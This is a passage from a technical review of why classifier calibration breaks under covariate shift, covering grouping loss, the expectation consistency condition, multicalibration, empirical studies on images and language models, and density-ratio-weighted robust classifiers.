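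So if a calibrated classifier gives some wrong probabilities, at least one shift in its inputs would break its calibration. Tasche points out that other shifts may leave it calibrated.

### A change of mix within one confidence level

Suppose a classifier gives 90% confidence to a group of inputs, of which 80% are easy and 20% are hard. It classifies 98% of the easy inputs correctly and 58% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%, so it is calibrated at this confidence level. If the inputs shift so that 20% of the group are easy and 80% are hard, accuracy falls to 66%, although neither the model nor the labelling rule has changed.

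| Share of hard inputs | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 96% | −6 points |
| 20% (training) | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 50% | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| 80% | 90% | 66% | 24 points |

A shift towards the easy inputs makes the classifier underconfident, as the first row shows. Calibration can break even when the boundary is in the right place. At 58% accuracy, the classifier may be predicting the more likely label for every hard input.

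The density ratio r(x), with the shifted distribution on top, gives a general formula. Let a(x) be the probability that the classifier's predicted label is correct at x. Among inputs with confidence s, accuracy after the shift is the average of r(x)·a(x) over the training distribution, divided by the average of r(x). If the classifier was calibrated in training, the average of a(x) is s, and therefore

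accuracy after the shift − s = Cov(r, a) / E[r],

where the covariance and the average are over training inputs with confidence s. In the example, the ratio is 4 for hard inputs and 0.25 for easy ones if the same share of all inputs gets 90% confidence as before. The average ratio is 1 and the covariance is −0.24, which gives the drop of 24 points.

The classifier becomes overconfident at a given confidence level if the inputs that become more common at that level tend to be ones it classifies less accurately. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that classifiers were less accurate on atypical inputs than on typical ones within the same range of confidence, which is a reason to expect overconfidence when later inputs are atypical of the training data.

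One shift can have opposite effects on calibration at different outputs. In an example by Tasche, 30% of training inputs have label 1. The single input x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for each label, centred at 1.5 for label 1 and at 0 for label 0. After the shift, x is centred at 2.5 and has a standard deviation of about 1.2. A crude classifier could check only whether x is above the true boundary, at about 1.3, and output the share of training inputs on the same side as x that have label 1.

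| Input | Reported probability of label 1 | True share after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.3 | 72% | 85% |
| Below 1.3 | 17% | 30% |

Above the boundary, the classifier predicts label 1 with 72% confidence and is right 85% of the time. Below it, the classifier predicts label 0 with 83% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. It is underconfident above the boundary and overconfident below it because inputs with larger x have become more common on both sides. Using its outputs to estimate the share of later inputs with label 1 would give 63% instead of the correct 76%.

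### Measuring the hidden variation

A quantity called the grouping loss measures how much the true probabilities vary among inputs with the same confidence. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a known decomposition of a classifier's loss into three parts: calibration loss, grouping loss and an irreducible loss due to noisy labels. With squared error, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probability among inputs that get the same output, averaged over outputs. For the 90% level in the example, counting a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the parts are:

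| Part of the squared error | Training mix | Reversed mix |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss | 0 | 0.0576 |
| Grouping loss | 0.0256 | 0.0256 |
| Irreducible loss | 0.0644 | 0.1988 |
| Total | 0.0900 | 0.2820 |

The grouping loss was there before the shift, when the calibration loss was zero. After the shift, the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the square root of the grouping loss times the standard deviation of the density ratio divided by its average. In the example, that limit is 0.16 × 1.5, or 24 points, which is exactly the gap that occurs. If the density ratio varies little within a confidence level, the gap is small even when the grouping loss is large.

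The true probabilities are unknown in practice, so nobody can compute the grouping loss directly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues split the inputs that receive the same confidence into regions and compare the label frequencies between them. If a calibrated classifier gives 70% to inputs in two regions, and the frequencies are 60% in one and 80% in the other, its probabilities must be wrong for many of those inputs. This method gives only a lower bound on the grouping loss, since it misses differences within a region. It also requires labelled examples from each region, so it can't detect errors in a region without training data.

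### The expectation consistency condition

Earlier papers, including *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020), had shown in examples and experiments that calibration on the training distribution can fail after a shift. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, state exactly when it carries over. Write s for the classifier's output, which is the full list of its label probabilities. Under covariate shift, the frequency of each label k among inputs with output s stays the same if and only if

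E_train[P(y = k | x) | s] = E_shifted[P(y = k | x) | s].

The expectation consistency condition requires that, among inputs with the same classifier output, the average true probability of each label is the same before and after the shift. If this condition holds, a classifier that was calibrated before the shift stays calibrated, and one that was miscalibrated keeps the same calibration gap at each output.

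By the law of total probability, the frequency of label k among inputs with output s equals the average of P(y = k | x, s) over those inputs. The classifier computes s from x, so s adds no information once x is known, and P(y = k | x, s) equals P(y = k | x). The label frequency is therefore the average of P(y = k | x) over the inputs with output s, both before and after the shift. Covariate shift leaves P(y = k | x) unchanged, so the label frequency at a given output can change only if the mix of inputs with that output changes.

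The theorem nearly restates the definition of calibration, but it corrects the common assumption that the training inputs must match the later ones as a whole. Importance weighting tries to achieve that match. Dong and colleagues point out that calibration only requires the average true probability at each output to stay the same, which is possible even when the two input distributions are very different. For example, a shift that doubles the number of inputs with 90% confidence does not harm calibration if 80% of those inputs are still easy.

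The paper's example has a single input x, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −0.5 in training and 0.5 after the shift. For x between −2 and 2, the true probability of label 1 is 1 − |x|/2, and the classifier outputs 1 − x²/4.

| x | Classifier's probability of label 1 | True probability of label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| −0.5 or 0.5 | 94% | 75% |
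| −1 or 1 | 75% | 50% |
| −1.2 or 1.2 | 64% | 40% |
| −1.5 or 1.5 | 44% | 25% |

The classifier gives a probability of 75% at both x = −1 and x = 1. Before the shift, 73% of the inputs with this output are at −1, and afterwards 73% are at 1. The true probability is 50% at both points, so half of the inputs with this output have label 1 both before and after the shift. The same reasoning applies to every other output. The two input distributions are mirror images, so each output is as common after the shift as before, and the overall calibration error doesn't change.

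The classifier in this example is far from calibrated. The true boundaries are at −1 and 1, but the learned ones are at about −1.41 and 1.41, so it predicts the wrong label for inputs between each true boundary and the learned one nearest it. The shift does not change these errors.

The example is also unusually favourable, because all inputs with the same output s have the same true probability, 1 − √(1 − s), so the grouping loss is zero. Tasche's earlier paper, *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021), links this property to sufficiency, which means that the output contains all the information the input gives about the label. Developers could estimate the formula from training data and use it to correct every output, and the correction would remain valid under any shift of inputs between −2 and 2. Without the correction, a shift that made some outputs more common could still change the ECE, which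 would rise to 25 points if all later inputs were at −1 or 1.

Dong and colleagues also prove a version for confidence alone, in which the average probability that the predicted label is correct must stay the same at each confidence level. Inputs with different predicted labels can share a confidence level, so calibration can also fail when the proportions of those labels change. Suppose that when a disease classifier is 90% confident, it is right in 84% of its illness predictions and 96% of its health predictions. It is calibrated at this level if the two predictions are equally common. If a shift raises the share of illness predictions to 80%, accuracy falls to about 86%, even if the mix of patients within each predicted label stays the same.

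The classifier's outputs alone aren't enough to check the condition, because it involves the true probabilities of the later inputs. Dong and colleagues estimate these probabilities with a second classifier to turn the condition into a training loss.

### Errors that cancel near the boundary

A low ECE on the training distribution doesn't show that a classifier's probabilities are right near the true boundary. If inputs near the true boundary get high confidence, ECE groups them with many easy inputs that get similar confidence but are far from both the true and learned boundaries, and the easy inputs dominate the group's average.

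Suppose that 2% of the training inputs with 90% confidence lie in a wedge where accuracy is 12%, and that accuracy on the other 98% is 91.6%. Average accuracy is then 90%, so this confidence level contributes nothing to the ECE. The classifier is slightly underconfident on most of these inputs and extremely overconfident on a few, and the two errors cancel. If a shift raises the wedge's share of these inputs to 40%, accuracy at this confidence level falls to 60%.

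The same cancellation occurs in the earlier example of logistic regression with a 20-degree error in its weights, where temperature scaling lowered the confidence to the correct average of 93%. Among inputs with this confidence, accuracy is 98% for those 2 standard deviations from the centre in one direction along the learned boundary, and 80% for those equally far in the other. A shift of all inputs along the boundary has opposite effects in the two directions:

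| Movement along the learned boundary | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 93% |
| 3 standard deviations towards the less accurate side | 93% | 66% |
| 3 standard deviations towards the more accurate side | 93% | 99% |

In the second row, about 15% of the inputs lie between the two boundaries.

High accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a classifier that gives label 1 a probability of either 20% or 70%. It is perfectly calibrated and always predicts the more likely label, yet its probability is wrong at every input. Among the inputs given 70%, for instance, 60% could have a true probability barely above 50%, while the other 40% have a true probability of 100%. If the inputs shifted so that only the first group remained, the classifier would be overconfident by almost 20 points.

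A more demanding test is to check calibration within groups. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic describe a range of requirements that runs from calibration on average over all inputs, through calibration within groups, to correct probabilities for each individual input. Multicalibration lies between the extremes and requires calibration within every group in a large family. In a more general form, it uses weights h(x) instead of groups and requires that

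E_train[h(x) · (y − s) | s] = 0

for every weight function h in the family, where s is the predicted probability of label 1 and y is 1 or 0. If the density ratio is one of these functions, we can set h = r. The equation then says that the average error is zero after the shift. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) credits Kim and colleagues with showing that a multicalibrated predictor stays calibrated if the family is large enough. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives a version for density ratios that the family can approximate well.

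Multicalibration would rule out the 90% example if the easy and hard inputs were among the groups, since the classifier would have to give the easy inputs 98% and the hard ones 58%. But someone has to choose groups that capture the relevant differences, and each group needs enough labelled examples to check it. The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs that the training distribution never produces.

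### The hard-easy effect in people

People's confidence shows a similar pattern, though part of it may come from how researchers measure it. In a typical experiment, people choose between two answers, such as which of two cities is larger, and state their confidence between 50% and 100%. They tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. A 1977 study found that overconfidence gave way to underconfidence when about 75% of answers were correct. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) argues that people know fairly well how reliable their clues are in everyday life, but appear overconfident when experimenters pick too many questions on which those clues mislead. The mix of questions would then change while confidence stayed the same. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence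 Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) supports this with a review of 130 sets of results. Average confidence was 73% on both selected questions and questions drawn at random from a defined population, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones. The paper also argues that much of the hard-easy effect is a statistical artefact. If people happen to guess well on one set of questions, their accuracy rises and their measured overconfidence falls by the same amount. *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle) shows that even people with perfectly calibrated confidence on every question would almost always display the effect across sets. Juslin and colleagues therefore measured difficulty and overconfidence on separate questions, and also corrected for random errors that can go only one way at the ends of the confidence scale. In their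 own data from randomly drawn questions, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each point of accuracy before these corrections and by 0.20 points after them, which was not clearly different from zero. The same artefact can arise with classifiers if researchers sort small groups of inputs by measured accuracy and then compare overconfidence on the same examples.

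## What measurements on real data show

Experiments on real data have repeatedly found that when inputs shift, a classifier's accuracy falls much more than its confidence, but they give less evidence about the cause. Testing the boundary mechanism directly would require the true label probabilities of the shifted inputs, which show how close each input is to the true boundary. The main studies of calibration under shift did not measure these probabilities. Most report averages over a whole test set, which can get worse because the learned boundary is in the wrong place or because many of the shifted inputs are ambiguous.

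Clear photographs allow an indirect test. The true label of a picture that plainly shows a dog is almost certain, so if a cat-or-dog classifier calls it a cat, the picture lies between the true boundary and the learned one. If the classifier is also confident, the picture is some way from the learned boundary, where confidence is only 50%.

### Corrupted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of calibration under shift. They tested networks of 20 and 50 layers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images, to which they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both worsened with stronger distortion. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images, gave a low ECE under weak distortions but a much higher one under strong distortions. Doubling the number of filters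 in the networks improved neither accuracy nor calibration at medium and high strengths.

These results are hard to interpret as evidence about boundaries because they average over two kinds of distorted picture. In some, the distortion has destroyed the information needed to identify the object. A strongly blurred cat may be indistinguishable from a blurred dog, in which case the true probability of "cat" is near 50% and high confidence would be an error near the true boundary. Many other distorted pictures still clearly show their object, and a confident error on one of those means that the learned boundary is misplaced.

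Ovadia and colleagues describe their distortions as covariate shift, which isn't always accurate. For example, they rotated handwritten digits, and a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9 but keeps its label. At large angles, rotation therefore changes the relation between image and label as well as the images themselves.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested 14 CIFAR-10 networks on 19 kinds of distortion. Overconfidence was greatest under four kinds of random noise, where confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points on average.

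### Unseen ages, breeds and species

Li and Hoiem (2020), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, left natural groups out of the training data instead of using artificial distortions. They pretrained an 18-layer network on pictures of places and repeated each experiment ten times.

| Task | Left out of training | Accuracy, familiar → unfamiliar | ECE, familiar → unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
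| Gender from a face | People under 18 or over 59 | 97.2% → 85.3% | 1.3% → 10.9% |
| Cat or dog | 3 cat breeds and 5 dog breeds | 98.4% → 90.5% | 1.0% → 7.8% |
| Mammal, bird, fish or herptile (reptile or amphibian) | Half of the subclasses in each group | 89.6% → 70.9% | 4.8% → 18.7% |

Among gender predictions with at least 99% confidence, errors were 12 times as common for the unfamiliar ages. In a fourth task, the shift was small because the training and test images came from two similar collections of Flickr photographs, and the ECE rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%.

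The cat-or-dog results come closest to the wedge example, because there are only two labels and a picture of a pet rarely leaves doubt about which is right. The network misclassified 9.5% of unfamiliar pets, compared with 1.6% of familiar ones. If the right label is almost always clear, nearly all of the misclassified pets lay between the learned and true boundaries.

The published averages also put a lower limit on the network's confidence in these errors. If all of the miscalibration was overconfidence, average confidence on the unfamiliar pets was 90.5% + 7.8%, or 98.3%. Correct predictions could contribute at most 90.5 points to this average, even if the network had 100% confidence in each one. At least 7.8 points must therefore come from the errors, which make up 9.5% of the pictures. Average confidence in the errors was then at least 7.8 / 9.5, or 82%, so most of the misclassified pets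 were not close to the learned boundary.

The gender results don't support that conclusion. A baby's face gives little information about its sex, so some of the unfamiliar faces may be truly ambiguous. The right confidence for those faces would be near 50%, and even the best possible classifier would make more errors on them than on adult faces.

Li and Hoiem attribute their results to a lack of training data for unfamiliar inputs, which leaves the classifier's probabilities for those inputs unconstrained. They also assume that P(y|x) is the same for familiar and unfamiliar inputs wherever the two overlap, so the shift is a covariate shift by assumption. Their explanation fits the data, but they didn't test it, since they didn't vary how much training data the unfamiliar groups had.

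### New subtypes of familiar categories

More recent experiments build on a test from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), which used 25 broad image categories. Classifiers learned each category from some of its subtypes and then had to recognise others. The paper found a large gap between seen and unseen subtypes, but it measured only accuracy.

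Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, also measured confidence. They trained networks to predict a broad category, such as "dog" or "fungus", and tested 22 combinations of five network designs and five datasets. Accuracy fell more than confidence in all 22. The table gives the results for a 50-layer network, except on CIFAR-100, where the network had 18 layers.

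| Dataset | Accuracy, seen → unseen subtypes | Confidence, seen → unseen subtypes | Confidence minus accuracy on unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 categories | 84.7% → 44.8% | 90.9% → 78.5% | 33.7 points |
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 21.6 points |
| ImageNet, 17 categories of living things | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 27.6 points |
| ImageNet, 26 categories of man-made things | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 26.5 points |
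| iNaturalist, 25 biological orders | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 19.3 points |

The iNaturalist network was already overconfident by 10 points on species it had seen, so the new species account for only about half of its overconfidence. On the other datasets, most of the overconfidence appeared with the new subtypes.

#### Comparison with corrupted images

Any loss of accuracy creates overconfidence if confidence stays the same, so Su and colleagues compared new subtypes with distorted pictures of seen subtypes. For each dataset except CIFAR-100, they adjusted the strength of the distortions until the 50-layer network lost as much accuracy on the distorted pictures as on the new subtypes. Confidence then fell by an average of 17.3 points on the distorted pictures and 9.9 points on the new subtypes.

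Both distortion and new subtypes caused overconfidence, and new subtypes caused more of it on all four datasets, although on iNaturalist only 3 of the 15 distortions could be matched. On the 25 ImageNet categories, both changes lowered accuracy by about 30 points, while confidence fell by 18.6 points under distortion and 10.8 points with new subtypes.

Older benchmarks that used corrupted images may therefore underestimate how overconfident a classifier will be on clear pictures of something new. Kang and colleagues had found that a network's features shrink on unfamiliar inputs, which could explain the difference if distortion shrinks them more than a new subtype does. Su and colleagues did not measure the size of the features, so this explanation remains untested.

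#### The effect of more varied training data

The 25 ImageNet categories varied widely in how many subtypes their training data included. Networks were generally less overconfident on new subtypes of a category when the training data included more subtypes of it. The rank correlation between the number of training subtypes and overconfidence was −0.82, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation.

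| Category | Subtypes in training | Accuracy, seen → unseen subtypes | ECE on unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 117 | 98.7% → 96.0% | 2.2% |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7% → 91.3% | 3.5% |
| Primate | 12 | 94.7% → 62.0% | 22.1% |
| Bear | 2 | 88.3% → 19.3% | 60.0% |
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0% → 5.3% | 80.6% |

The network's accuracy on seen subtypes did not help predict its overconfidence once Su and colleagues accounted for the number of subtypes. This is evidence against the idea that the badly affected categories were simply hard to recognise.

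The same reasoning as for the unfamiliar pets puts the network's average confidence in its errors on the big cats at 85% or more. Wrong or disputable labels could explain some of these errors, particularly since "cat" is a separate category, but they are unlikely to explain an accuracy as low as 5%. The network's boundary must therefore have been on the wrong side of most of these animals.

A correlation across categories could have other causes, so Su and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they trained networks on one, two, three or four subtypes per category while keeping the number of images per category fixed.

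| Subtypes per category | Accuracy on seen subtypes | Accuracy on unseen subtypes | ECE on unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8% | 26.1% | 32.5% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 35.9% | 32.2% |
| 3 | 85.6% | 44.4% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 45.8% | 25.8% |

Making the training data more varied, without adding more of it, reduced overconfidence. But ECE fell much less than accuracy rose. If the ECE was almost entirely overconfidence, as in the main experiments, the networks' average confidence on unseen subtypes also rose, from about 59% to 72%.

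This experiment is good evidence that gaps in the training data cause confident errors, but it does not show that the errors are concentrated near the true boundary. An unseen breed of dog may be unmistakably a dog or may look much like an animal from another category, and the results do not separate these cases. Researchers could separate them by asking many people to label each picture and using their disagreement as a rough estimate of how close the picture is to the true boundary.

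#### Familiar features and misleading averages

The networks' internal features help explain why confidence stayed high. Su and colleagues measured how far each picture's features were from the average features of the nearest category. This distance did not identify new subtypes. A randomly chosen picture of a new subtype was farther away than a randomly chosen picture of a familiar one only 45% to 47% of the time, slightly less often than expected by chance.

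Su and colleagues attribute this to training on broad labels, which doesn't push the network to separate the subtypes within a category. The result resembles the overlap that Pearce and colleagues found, where unfamiliar images have the same final features as familiar ones. A network pretrained on ImageNet's 1,000 narrower classes did better. The distance test gave the right order 75% of the time, and ECE rose by 12.8 points on new subtypes instead of 19.2. Accuracy fell by about as much as before, so the smaller rise in ECE came mainly from lower confidence.

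An average can hide large differences between categories. Across the 25 categories, the network was overconfident by about 22 points on average, which is not close to the figure for either dogs or big cats. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Aggregation hides out of distribution generalization failures from spurious correlations*, found a similar problem with accuracy. Models that are more accurate on the training distribution usually do better on shifted test sets as a whole, but the researchers identified coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of a standard test set, on which the more accurate models did worse.

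### Language models on harder questions

For language models, the effect of a shift is easy to confuse with the effect of harder questions. ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions, has two parts, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on one part and tested it on the same part or the other. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a new method that keeps the model close to an earlier, less confident version of itself.

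| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary ECE | New method's accuracy | New method's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | 92.8% | 6.5% | 92.7% | 1.7% |
| Easy | Challenge | 79.8% | 18.3% | 77.6% | 9.3% |
| Challenge | Challenge | 81.3% | 17.2% | 80.9% | 3.6% |

Under ordinary fine-tuning, the ECE nearly tripled from the first row to the second. It was still almost that high when the model had learned from challenge questions (third row), so only about 1 of the 12 points of increase is due to fine-tuning on the wrong questions. The rest comes from harder questions, on which this kind of fine-tuning produces overconfidence anyway.

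The shift had a larger measured effect with the new method. Its ECE on challenge questions was 3.6% after fine-tuning on such questions and 9.3% after fine-tuning on easy ones, a difference of nearly 6 points. Ordinary fine-tuning may hide this effect because the model is already so overconfident on challenge questions. The new method had lower ECE than ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy after the shift was about 2 points lower.

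The same model, fine-tuned on easy questions in the ordinary way, had an ECE of 6.7% on SciQ, another set of science questions, and 25.4% on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. Fine-tuning on SciQ itself gave an ECE of 6.4% on that dataset, so the shift again made little difference there.

None of these figures isolates inputs for which the model had little training data. Llama3-8B was trained on a vast amount of text before fine-tuning, and challenge questions may be no rarer in that text than easy ones. The figures are also averages over each dataset, so they don't isolate questions near a boundary.

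Xie and colleagues studied images closer to the boundary in an experiment on CIFAR-10, without a shift. They picked out the images on which a partly trained network had low confidence. These tended to lie near the edges of the class clusters in the network's features. As ordinary training continued, the network's confidence in them rose until it nearly matched its confidence in the other images, while accuracy improved only slightly. This rise fits the logit growth that Soudry and colleagues described. However, the experiment concerns the learned boundary rather than the true one, and some of these images may have been clear to a person.

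#### Reasoning models across languages and subjects

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, studied nine models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) in its response. This confidence was too high on average, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10.2% on mathematics and 29.3% on general questions. The ECE was higher when the model was less accurate on the dataset.

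They then corrected the token probabilities without using any correct answers. They generated two responses to each calibration question, checked whether the two agreed, and fitted a curve that turns token probability into the expected rate of agreement. In a second version, they first learned a new confidence score from the model's internal features. The table compares results using calibration questions from the test dataset with results using questions from a different dataset on the same kind of task.

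| Confidence measure | Mathematics, same → different dataset | General questions, same → different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncorrected | 10.2% → 10.1% | 29.3% → 29.0% |
| Token probability, corrected | 4.5% → 14.0% | 9.4% → 18.0% |
| Learned score, corrected | 4.6% → 9.5% | 11.9% → 15.7% |

The first row hardly changes because uncorrected token probabilities don't depend on the calibration questions. The shift in this experiment is between the calibration questions and the test questions, while each language model stays the same. The results show that a correction can fail on a new subject, and in mathematics it made token probabilities worse than no correction. The results don't show whether the models are more overconfident on subjects that were rare in their training.

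To test a shift in language, the researchers used mathematics problems in eight languages, fitting the correction on some languages and testing it on others. Averaged over models and groups of languages, the ECE was 13.5% for uncorrected token probabilities, 8.1% for corrected ones and 7.6% for the learned score. This task is only loosely comparable to classification because the answers are free text, with no fixed set of labels and no boundaries between them.

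### Confidence as a guide to which predictions are wrong

Confidence that is too high on average can still be useful if it is lower for wrong predictions than for right ones. A common score for this is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so assigning confidence at random would score 50%. The 14 networks that Kalita and Singh tested scored 92% on undistorted images and still scored 84% overall on images with the 19 kinds of distortion.

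The measure of confidence in these results is the margin, the difference between the two highest logits, which is 0 at the learned boundary. A small change to an image can change the predicted label only if it moves the logits by a distance of at least the margin divided by √2. With a margin of 4, for example, the logits must move by at least 2.8.

Kalita and Singh rotated, blurred or otherwise slightly altered images and measured how far the logits moved. Among undistorted images with similar margins, this movement barely distinguished right predictions from wrong ones, with a score of 51.5%. The errors on undistorted images were thus concentrated near the learned boundary, where confidence is low. One would expect this if the learned and true boundaries are close together where training examples are common.

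Random noise weakened this pattern. Under noise, the margin scored only 75%, while a measure of how much a slight blur changed the prediction scored 88%. Kalita and Singh explain that blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes was probably a response to the noise rather than to the object. This suggests noise often moves an image well past the learned boundary, although these experiments do not show how many noisy images remained clear enough to classify.

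Adversarial attacks, which search for a small change to an image that makes the classifier give the wrong label, reversed the pattern. The classifier was usually more confident about attacked images than untouched ones. When the attack could change each colour value by at most 2 of its 255 steps, an attacked image had a 37% chance of getting lower confidence than an untouched one. When the limit was 8 steps, the chance was 2%.

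Such a faint change hardly affects what a person sees, so the true label stays the same. Attacked images are therefore clear examples of inputs that lie between the learned and true boundaries and are confidently misclassified. But the attacker uses the classifier and the correct label to search for exactly these errors. The results prove that such inputs exist very close to ordinary images, but they don't show how often an ordinary shift produces them.

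Confidence was also a worse guide on new subtypes, though the decline was smaller. For the 25 ImageNet categories, Su and colleagues found that the score fell from 93% on seen subtypes to 78% on unseen ones. Fitting a single temperature with the labels of the unseen subtypes would have reduced their ECE to between 2% and 5%. Someone who already has those labels can therefore easily correct the average overconfidence, but the extra errors would remain, as would most of the difficulty in identifying them.

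### Image-text models

Some models appear to be underconfident. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each label. It scores each match by cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned these similarities directly into probabilities with softmax. On a range of datasets, all labels got almost the same probability, even when the prediction was right.

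This underconfidence comes mostly from the small scale of the similarities. With ten labels, the highest possible probability is e / (e + 9/e), or 45%, and with 1,000 labels it is 0.7%. If the similarity is 0.3 for one of ten labels and 0.2 for each of the others, the first label gets a probability of 11%. Dividing all similarities by a temperature of 0.01 raises that to 99.96% without changing what the model has learned. The result therefore doesn't contradict the overconfidence of ordinary classifiers after a shift. Li and colleagues add that no temperature suits every dataset, and that a temperature fitted on labelled training data often works poorly after a shift.

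Wang and Nalisnick (2026) provide a more serious counterexample in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*. They told models that process both images and text to abstain when uncertain. On natural images, such as those in ImageNet, this instruction alone gave near-perfect robustness in several settings. It did not work for classifying galaxy shapes. They attribute this failure to a lack of specialised knowledge.

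The contrast suggests that broad training data can prevent many confident errors. Su and colleagues also found less overconfidence after training on narrower classes, which suggests the same. But neither result shows that galaxies were rare in these models' training data, or that the errors lay near a true boundary. Abstaining when asked is also a different skill from giving calibrated probabilities.

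### Shifts in which the labelling rule changes too

Some of these experiments change both the inputs and P(y|x). New subtypes come close to a pure covariate shift, since the definition of a dog does not depend on which breeds were in the training data. But if a seen species from one biological order looks just like an unseen species from another, the same picture has one label in training and the other in the test, so P(y|x) has changed. Clear pictures of distinctive animals avoid this problem. Su and colleagues note that their shift does not fit neatly into the usual categories.

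Kalita and Singh studied retinal scans from four classes, including healthy retinas and retinas with drusen, which are small deposits under the retina. Drusen made up 8.0% of the training images and healthy retinas 47.2%, but the official test set contains equal numbers of all four classes. If scans within each class look the same in both sets, the true odds that a given scan shows drusen rather than a healthy retina are 5.9 times (47.2 / 8.0) as high in the test set. The true boundary between the two classes therefore moves, as it does for the rare classes in ImageNet-LT.

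One network with frozen features recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and the average over 33 training runs with several networks was 14%. Kalita and Singh then corrected for the known change in class frequencies by adding to each class's logit the logarithm of the ratio of its test frequency to its training frequency. This correction raised the share of drusen scans recognised to 53% without further training.

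Researchers reproduced the problem with CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the training images from two of the ten classes, while keeping the test set balanced. The network's accuracy on these two classes fell from 77% to 9%. When the researchers slightly altered the images from these classes, an average of 82% of its predictions stayed the same, compared with 87% before the removal. These stable errors have at least two causes, although they look much like errors from a gap in the training data. The network had few examples of the two classes, and the training frequencies justified favouring the other eight. Correcting the logits for the class frequencies addresses only the second cause.

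## What happens when confidence is tied to the amount of training data

Several methods make a classifier less confident where training examples were rare, which provides a test of the explanation so far. If confident errors come from a misplaced boundary and from logits that don't reflect how scarce the data is, these methods should reduce log loss after a shift but leave most of the misclassifications uncorrected. Most of the results fit this prediction. Moving the boundary to the right place requires labeled examples from the new region or a correct assumption about it.

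### Multiplying the logit by a density ratio

In *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (2014), Liu and Ziebart derived a classifier whose confidence depends directly on how common an input was in training. They set up a game between two players. One chooses label probabilities to minimize the average log loss on the shifted distribution. The other chooses the true label probabilities to maximize that loss, but these must match certain averages in the training data, such as the share of examples with label 1 and the average of each input variable among those examples. The solution is the most uncertain set of label probabilities on the shifted distribution that still matches these averages.

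With two labels, the solution takes only a few lines to derive. Write q(x) for the probability of label 1, φ(x) for the vector of input features and H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) for the entropy, which measures uncertainty. The task is to maximise

E_shifted[H(q(x))] subject to E_train[q(x) · φ(x)] = E_train[y · φ(x)].

We attach a weight vector θ to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to q(x) at a single input to zero. The derivative of the entropy is minus the logit of q(x), so

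−P_shifted(x) · logit(x) + P_train(x) · θ · φ(x) = 0,

and therefore

logit(x) = (P_train(x) / P_shifted(x)) · θ · φ(x).

Without the ratio, this is ordinary logistic regression. The training density is in the numerator, so the ratio is the inverse of r(x). The table shows how the ratio affects the prediction for an input where θ · φ(x) is 4.

| Training density / shifted density | Logit | Probability of label 1 |
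|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 99.97% |
| 1 | 4 | 98% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

The table holds θ fixed, but training chooses θ with the ratio in the formula, so the weights can partly compensate. In the wedge example, suppose half of the later inputs come from the training distribution and half from the right side. The ratio is then 2 everywhere on the left and 0 on the right. Training halves the weights, which leaves the classifier exactly correct on the left, and the ratio of 0 gives every input on the right a probability of 50%.

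At (1.5, 1), inside the wedge, this lowers the expected log loss from 3.54 to 0.69. But at (1.5, −0.5), where the original classifier was correct, the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.69. The new classifier makes no confident errors on the right side because it gives each class a probability of about 0.5 there.

Liu and Ziebart compared their robust classifier with ordinary and importance-weighted logistic regression on invented two-dimensional data. Both regressions were highly certain in areas with many later inputs but few training examples, while the robust classifier was uncertain all around the edges of the training data. They argue that the labels in these areas could take either value with almost no effect on the training averages, so the data don't justify certainty.

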